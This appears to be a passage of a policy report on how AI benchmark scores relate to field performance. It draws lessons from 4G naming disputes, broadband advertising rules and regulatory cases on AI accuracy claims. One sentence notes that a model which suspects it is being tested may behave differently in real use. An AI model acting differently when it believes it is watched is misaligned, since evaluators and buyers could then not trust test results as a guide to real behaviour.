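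The two Claude episodes support this view. In 2025 and again in 2026, users noticed a decline that Anthropic's evaluations missed. Anthropic said that people who posted specific examples or used its feedback command helped it find the causes. A user who knows a project well and clearly remembers last week's results can notice small declines, even if a single complaint proves little.

A speed test is easier to score than a legal memo, because a megabit is the same on every phone but someone has to decide whether the memo is correct. A client who trusts a wrong memo will record it as a success. The Oxford trial could detect bad decisions only because doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

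Field data on AI are also mostly private. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited its own engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which protected users but slowed the search for the faults. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied real requests to open models through a service that their company runs. They published relative volumes but withheld the underlying logs because they contain sensitive customer information. Outsiders can't recheck such results. A developer with full access to its own logs could report results only from the group of customers that makes its model look best, which would again be a peak score.

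Users also choose which tasks to give a model, so the better of two models can have worse overall results in use. In this invented example, the newer model is better at every kind of task, but people trust it with more of the hard ones.

| | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 95% | 90% |
| Success on hard tasks | 60% | 40% |
| Share of its work that is hard | 50% | 10% |
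| Success rate in the field | 77.5% | 85% |

Someone who saw only the last row would buy the older model. A benchmark avoids this mistake by giving both models the same tasks. A randomized trial can avoid it too, but only while people are willing to follow the randomization, and METR's second trial suggests that they become less willing as the tools improve. Opensignal could rely on ordinary use partly because people don't reserve easier downloads for faster phones.

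Field results also come too late for a company choosing a model on launch day. METR published the results of its second trial in late February 2026, six months after the trial began and in the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The results of the Oxford trial appeared when GPT-4o was nearly two years old.

Late results can still be useful. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older open models, such as Qwen2.5-72B, after newer versions came out, possibly because they had already tested and adjusted their software around them. A field study published a year after launch could help those customers. It would also show how far to trust the next launch score from the same developer.

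Laboratory tests have a limit of their own here, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in use.

### How closely scores and outcomes agree

Few studies compare benchmark scores with results at work across many models, so there is no reliable figure for the correlation. METR's patch review, which covers five models, comes closest. It supports using scores to compare model generations. The automatic grader passed 30 patches from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers would also have merged more of the newer model's patches.

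Test scores and results in use agree less closely when models are similar in strength. The number of passing patches rose from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60 for Claude Opus 4, but the share that maintainers would merge barely changed. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, but METR judged its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. A buyer who chose GPT-5 over Claude Opus 4 for its higher score could have had more code to rewrite.

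METR also estimates that the merge rate rose more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 points a year. If so, the scores exaggerated progress as well as the level of performance. Exaggerating progress is the more harmful fault, as it was with fuel economy. But the evidence is weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that led the field at release. On one of the three projects, the merge rate rose faster than the benchmark score.

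*How far behind are open models* finds the same trend on public and private benchmarks. Closed models lead open ones on both, but the public benchmarks understate that lead by almost a factor of two. Private benchmarks don't measure performance in the field, and some of the extra gap may come from hosting companies that serve the open models badly.

None of this lets a buyer convert a score into hours saved. The first METR trial found that people worked more slowly with models that solved around half of a respected benchmark. The Oxford trial found no benefit from models that nearly always gave the right answer on their own. Both scores accurately measured the model working alone, but the buyer wanted to know how well a person would work with it.

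Human review of a small sample of a model's work could make its test scores more informative without replacing them. In METR's study, maintainers would have merged about 39% of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. Reviewing about 100 passing patches from a new model would estimate the share maintainers would merge to within roughly 10 percentage points. Testers could do this in the weeks around a launch, long before a field trial was finished. They would have to repeat it for every model, because GPT-5's results suggest that the right correction for one developer's models may be wrong for another's.

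## Who could set the conditions and police the claims

A developer could pay people to review a sample of its model's work before launch, or publish typical performance beside its headline score, but few will volunteer a lower number if their rivals don't. Someone would have to write a rule, revise it as models change and act against companies that break it. The ITU had detailed test conditions for 4G but could not control who used the name, which suggests that writing the conditions is easier than enforcing them.

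### The dispute over the name 4G

The ITU (2010) announced on October 21, 2010 that it had finished assessing six proposals, which the industry had by then combined into two technologies, LTE-Advanced and WirelessMAN-Advanced. It wrote that both qualified as "true 4G technologies". Customers could not buy either, and the ITU did not expect to publish the detailed specifications until early 2012.

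Phone companies called their networks 4G anyway. On November 2, T-Mobile began advertising itself as "America's Largest 4G Network", according to eWeek's *LTE-Advanced is a 4G Technology, ITU Says* (2010). Its network ran on HSPA+, an improved version of 3G. T-Mobile's chief technology officer put the theoretical speed at 21 Mbit/s and the average at nearly 5 Mbit/s. Verizon was about to open a network that used first-generation LTE, and called it "the most advanced 4G network in the world". Sprint sold WiMAX as 4G.

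No operator could easily stop calling its network 4G, because it would have looked a generation behind a rival that used the name for a similar network. T-Mobile defended its claim by saying that HSPA+ often beat WiMAX. Even the industry's own trade group, 4G Americas, could not prevent such claims. It had written that calling anything 4G before the ITU defined the term was "simply a marketing spin", yet T-Mobile sat on its board.

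IEEE 802, the committee that wrote WirelessMAN-Advanced, one of the two approved technologies, also objected. Companies were selling its older WiMAX technology as 4G too. In a letter of December 1, 2010, *ITU’s use of the term “4G” with respect to IMT-Advanced*, the committee complained that a narrow definition would disrupt existing products and documents, and asked the ITU to clarify. It added that the ITU's own working party had already decided to recommend against using the term.

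Five days later, in a second press release, the ITU (2010) dropped its exclusive definition of "4G" after less than seven weeks. It conceded that the term was undefined and might also apply to LTE, WiMAX and improved 3G with "a substantial level of improvement" over the first 3G systems, but gave no figure for "substantial".

Engadget's *ITU capitulates, admits that the term '4G' could apply to LTE* argued that the retreat mattered little in practice, since the operators had never planned to follow the ITU. That is probably right, and it shows how little the technical standard had to do with the advertised name. The ITU decided which technologies were IMT-Advanced and never included HSPA+, but anyone could advertise a service as "4G". When the ITU approved the final specifications in 2012, IEEE ComSoc wondered whether operators would have to sell the approved technologies as "5G" to distinguish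 them from what they already called 4G.

Similarly, an AI benchmark's owner can keep a result off its leaderboard, but the developer can still announce the number. The owner has more power if it holds a trademark, as MLCommons does for MLPerf, because it can stop a company that breaks the rules from using the name, though nobody can do that for "state of the art" or "AGI".

### Rules on advertised speeds

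Regulators had more success when they wrote rules for the claims themselves. In the UK, the committees CAP and BCAP write the advertising codes. Until 2018, they accepted an "up to" speed in a broadband advertisement if at least 10% of customers could get it. Under guidance that took effect on May 23, 2018, at least 50% of customers should be able to get the advertised speed at peak time, and the advertisement should call it "average". According to the committees' *Broadband speed claims*, peak time is 8 to 10 p.m., and the provider should be able to demonstrate the speed.

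For example, suppose a provider has ten customers, whose evening speeds are 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 and 17 Mbit/s. If speeds were the same all day, the old guidance would have allowed "up to 17". The new guidance allows "average 11", because five of the ten customers get at least that. This "average" is a median (the mean is 10.1), and it doesn't show that one customer gets only 3. In the terms used for AI scores, the committees replaced something close to a peak score with typical performance, and did not require a floor.

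Advertised speeds changed within weeks. The consumer group Which? found that 11 major suppliers had cut the advertised speed of some deals, and that the advertised speeds of the cheapest deals fell by an average of 41%, as Fibre Systems reported. Engadget's *New rules are killing deceptive broadband ads in the UK* (2018) gives the typical change as a drop from "up to 17 Mbps" to 10 or 11 Mbps. Across all packages of up to 100 Mbps from the 12 biggest providers, the drop was 15%. Virgin Media, however, raised its advertised speeds.

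This is strong evidence that a rule can change headline figures. The networks can hardly have slowed by 41% between May and August, so the rule is by far the most likely cause. The accuracy of the new figures is less clear. Before the change, Which? had found that households were paying for services 51% slower than advertised, but that finding covered broadband in general, while the 41% cut covered only the cheapest deals.

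Some providers responded by advertising less information about speed. Computer Weekly's *Advertised broadband speeds dropping across UK* reports that most had either cut their advertised speeds or stopped making speed claims. TalkTalk removed its speed claims. ISPreview (2018) noted that Virgin Media was the only one of the biggest providers still mentioning upload speeds on its main product pages. Quite a few smaller companies kept their old "up to" figures, and ISPreview did not expect the regulator to pursue them quickly.

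CAP advises that its guidance also covers mobile data and that upload claims should follow the same principles, but it can't make a company advertise a speed. AI developers could similarly drop any benchmark on which typical performance looks poor and call the new model "our most capable yet", which would leave buyers knowing less than they do now.

In the United States, the communications regulator, the FCC, requires internet providers to display a label at the point of sale showing typical download and upload speeds, typical delay, prices and contract terms. Providers must give these figures even if they would rather not mention speed. The label began in 2016 as a voluntary format. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC’s Streamlined Broadband Label Rules Take Effect September 14* reports that the FCC kept the typical speeds when it simplified the labels in 2026. Groups representing small and rural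 providers had argued that compliance often required outside lawyers, a cost that a long disclosure form could also impose on a small AI company.

The European Union comes closest to requiring peak, typical and minimum figures together. Its 2015 regulation on open internet access requires contracts for fixed lines to state the minimum, normally available, maximum and advertised speeds. European regulators interpret the minimum as the lowest speed the provider promises to deliver, the normal speed as what a customer can expect most of the time, and the maximum as what a customer can expect at least some of the time. If an officially certified tool shows that a line regularly falls well short, the customer can seek the usual remedies for breach of contract. Mobile operators have to state only an estimated maximum and the advertised speed, perhaps because a phone's speed depends so much on its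 location.

It is less clear whether the American labels or the European contract terms changed what companies advertise. The UK committees changed the number that people saw first, whereas many customers see a label or a contract only when they are about to buy, after an advertisement has brought them there.

### Guidance on testing AI

Official guidance on AI tests covers many of the right conditions, but most of it is voluntary. NIST released the draft of its AI 800-2 guidance on January 30, 2026, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked readers which practices were established and which were emerging. One reply, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), presented researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. The comment period closed on March 31, and NIST does not appear to have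 issued a final version since.

NIST has also moved towards tests that differ between organisations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that NIST's AI 200-2 draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. A hospital testing a system on its own records would find this more useful than a leaderboard, but nobody could compare its score with another hospital's. NIST's new testing programme is closer to the ITU's approach. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

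The most detailed official list of conditions comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to report the effort level, which company hosted the model, whether its safeguards were on, how they combined repeated attempts, and which settings they tried and rejected. NAAIMES takes a middle position on fixed conditions, advising that testers should always score answers in the same way but decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn.

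NAAIMES also wants testers to tune their settings on one set of tasks and report results from another. Its rule of thumb is to use 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, though it says the exact split should depend on the case. This would remove the bonus from reporting the best of several runs, but it would also make the result less precise. On a 500-task benchmark, 100 to 150 tasks would be left for the final score. A model that passes 60% of them would have a margin of error of about 8 to 10 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 points if all 500 were used.

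The network wrote this guidance for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. It excluded tests of AI agents, although many of the practices also apply to them. The harness has made the largest differences in agent tests, so a tester has to look elsewhere for the conditions that matter most.

The EU's AI Act is binding and relies on benchmarks in several places. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission note that benchmarks will help regulators decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Benchmarks will also inform the accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. After reviewing about 110 critical studies, the researchers describe benchmarks as "far from standardised". A developer that wants to avoid the stricter duties for models judged to pose systemic risks has a reason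 to prefer a low score, as it does in a risk report.

The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy, and the metric they used, in the instructions for use. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must describe their evaluations and results in technical documentation. That documentation is for regulators, and the Act does not require developers to publish it, so it is of little help to someone reading a launch announcement.

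The EU's voluntary code of practice adds requirements for the quality of safety tests. NAAIMES points out that an appendix requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which mean that the result should not be an artefact of the test, should carry over to real conditions, and should be repeatable by another tester. A developer that signs the code accepts these duties for its safety evaluations, but not for its marketing.

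Industry rules and international standards have a similarly limited reach. MLPerf's detailed rules bind only the companies that submit results. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a specification for measuring how well machine-learning systems sort items into categories, but it is voluntary and predates today's agents. The ITU's recommendations on AI are also voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

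| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Good practice in choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | Nobody |
| NAAIMES guidance | A record of effort level, host, safeguards, attempts and scoring | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Accuracy figures for high-risk systems, and evaluation records for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies that supply them in the EU |
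| EU code of practice | Valid, reproducible safety tests with strong elicitation | Developers that sign it |
| MLPerf rules | Fixed data, accuracy limits and documented settings | Companies that submit results |

Developers and testers agree on much of what a report should contain. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a 2026 OpenAI playbook that requires outside assessors to disclose the system they tested, its tools and harness, their elicitation methods and their validity checks. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute had independently reached the same requirement. OpenAI's own launch table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't name the effort level behind each score, so it gives readers less information than OpenAI expects from outside assessors.

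### Cases about accuracy claims

Governments can also use ordinary laws against deceptive advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this with Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while its customers mostly submitted marketing text. On AI-generated text that was not academic, the model was right about 53% of the time.

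This is close to the problem with benchmark scores. Even if the tool reached 98% on academic writing, that would not support a claim about blog posts. The FTC could object without a special rule on AI testing because US law already requires companies to have evidence for what they advertise.

Workado agreed not to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it had "competent and reliable evidence", and to keep that evidence. Under the proposed terms, it also had to post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The FTC approved the final order 3–0. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the approval to August 28, 2025. Each violation can cost up to $53,088. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell, warns that the standard for competent evidence about AI performance is still developing.

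Texas obtained terms closer to a rule on test conditions. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records, and at least four Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

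To be 95% confident in Pieces' claim that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A hospital could judge the claim for itself if it knew how many summaries Pieces had checked and what Pieces counted as "severe".

The September 2024 settlement binds Pieces for five years. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), whenever the company advertises a metric or benchmark for its generative AI, it must either explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. An audit may make the number more trustworthy, but it gives readers less information about the conditions. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against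 Health Care AI Company* adds that Pieces paid nothing, and that under Texas law a breach of the agreement would count as initial evidence of a breach of consumer law.

The American advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD), which reviews claims and recommends changes. In August 2026 it reviewed claims about SafelyYou's camera system, which detects falls in care homes. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) reports that the evidence supported the claim of "over 99% accuracy". NAD still recommended that SafelyYou disclose the basis of the claim, including that it came from a single study, and the company agreed. By the same reasoning, a developer should disclose if a headline score came from a single run, even if the score is sound.

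NAD also asked the maker of another fall detector about a claim that 99% accuracy meant "no more false alerts", as Kelley Drye's *NAD Continues to Scrutinize AI Claims* describes. That doesn't follow, because a camera that judged 200 harmless movements a day and got 1% of them wrong would raise two false alarms daily. NAD found the claim through its routine monitoring, so a regulator of this kind doesn't have to wait for a complaint.

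Another NAD decision distinguishes a tested model from the product sold. Dorel, which makes baby equipment, claimed that AI in its bassinets could interpret a baby's cries. It had evidence of about 92% accuracy and could show that the accuracy held up in the bassinet itself. Mondaq quotes NAD's view that a company needs "verification that the specific AI model performs in the product being sold". Under that standard, OpenAI's 100% on ExploitBench would not have supported a claim about its product, because the run didn't include the product's safeguards.

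None of these cases concerned a leading developer's benchmark scores, and such a case would be harder to win. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% was a real result that ARC Prize had measured on a named test. A regulator would have to argue that readers took the score as a promise about the product in general use, and that OpenAI lacked evidence for that promise. The existing cases therefore help regulators challenge inflated claims about what a product does for its customers, but they help much less against a true score that a developer chose because it was the highest.

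### Whether the rules could keep up

The most practical objection to ITU-style conditions is that they would take too long to set. The ITU published its requirements for IMT-Advanced in 2008 and approved the specifications in 2012. Leading models went from below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly 100% in about six months in 2026. A standards body that started work when the benchmark came out and kept to the ITU's schedule would finish in 2029 or 2030.

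| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| IMT-Advanced, from requirements to approved specifications | Three to four years |
| ITU assessment of the six 4G proposals | One year |
| UK speed guidance, waiting period after its announcement | Six months |
| ARC-AGI-3, from below 1% to nearly 100% | About six months |
| Workado case, from proposed to final order | Four months |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ITU, because its years of work included time for engineers to develop the technologies. But ARC-AGI-3 stayed difficult for half as long as it took just to assess the six proposals.

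The test conditions also affect how soon a benchmark appears saturated. GPT-6 Astra came close to 100% only with the Provider Adapter harness, so ARC-AGI-3 could still distinguish stronger models under the Standard harness. But ARC Prize had by then decided to report both, so a regulation written in the spring that required only the Standard harness would have been out of date by September.

Benchmark owners can move faster than governments. Terminal-Bench's owners, for example, changed its resource limits. If anyone sets detailed test conditions, it will probably have to be the people who run the tests.

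Rules on disclosure can last longer, because they don't need to name a test. The UK's guidance on broadband applies to both old copper lines and new fibre, because it specifies a share of customers and a time of day. The terms Pieces accepted cover any benchmark it may advertise. An AI rule could likewise require any benchmark score to appear with the harness, effort level, number of attempts and cost.

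Several proposals from 2026 take this approach. *Evaluation Cards* lists questions that fit almost any evaluation, such as whether the released model differs from the tested one and whether the developer ran tests that it did not report. It also asks for a timeline from the test runs to the results' release, which would have helped readers follow the changes OpenAI made to its GPT-6 Astra figures. *Benchmark Contamination* suggests that testers who can't publish their method for generating new questions should name a date after which scores are no longer comparable. It would also let testers write "not controlled" for a problem they have not dealt with, so that admitting a gap does not count as a failure.

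Companies can disclose details about a secret test without compromising it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) would require companies that rely on benchmarks for legal compliance to disclose how difficult the questions are, whether anyone checked for leakage, and when the benchmark last changed substantially, while keeping the questions in current use private.

The proposals differ on who should demand the information. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) argues that developers who receive substantial computing power from the Indian government should report scores on a set of benchmarks, disclose the version, harness, prompts and tools, and have outsiders run some of the tests. The government would review the set regularly. The government could easily enforce these requirements by making them a condition of support, but they would not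 apply to a company that pays for its own computers.

A leaderboard's owner could act without any government. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* suggests that the owner accept a file describing the test conditions with each score, check the file automatically, and show in the public table which items the developer disclosed. This is probably the cheapest proposal, since the owner would not have to run any models. Developers that want a place on a respected leaderboard would have a reason to disclose their test conditions.

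Disclosure rules also go out of date, but more slowly than tests do. A list of required disclosures drawn up in 2022 would have included the wording of the prompt but probably not the effort level, a setting most models did not yet have. Nor would it have included how often a safety filter passed a question to an older model, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Someone would have to revise the list every year or two. A standards agency could manage that, but it could not manage to replace a benchmark every six months.

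The more serious weakness is that a company can disclose everything and still mislead most readers. OpenAI's disclosure about effort levels, for example, is in a note under the table. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* concedes that a paper could disclose every item and still use the wrong benchmark or a leaked one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls transparency "a weak governance instrument", though one that stronger measures depend on.

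British broadband advertising had the same weakness. Advertisers used the words "up to" to show that the speed was a maximum. Even so, after research into how consumers understood the figures, the UK's advertising regulator, the ASA, announced guidance that changed the figures themselves, whereas a footnote would have left them unchanged.

An equivalent rule for AI would specify which statistic may come first in an announcement, without naming a benchmark. It might require the headline score to come from settings that at least half of customers use, with one attempt per task. A developer can find those settings in its own records. A model has no customers on launch day, so the developer would have to use the product's default settings. The developer could set a generous default for the launch and lower it a month later, so the rule would also have to require a new score whenever the default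 changed.

Enforcement would still be slower than model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a case about the first model that took as long as the last stage of Workado's would have ended after the second had replaced it. The penalty would come too late for anyone who had chosen the model because of its score. But the Workado order lasts 20 years and covers every AI detector the company sells during that period. A developer under a similar order would have to keep evidence for its claims about each new model it released.
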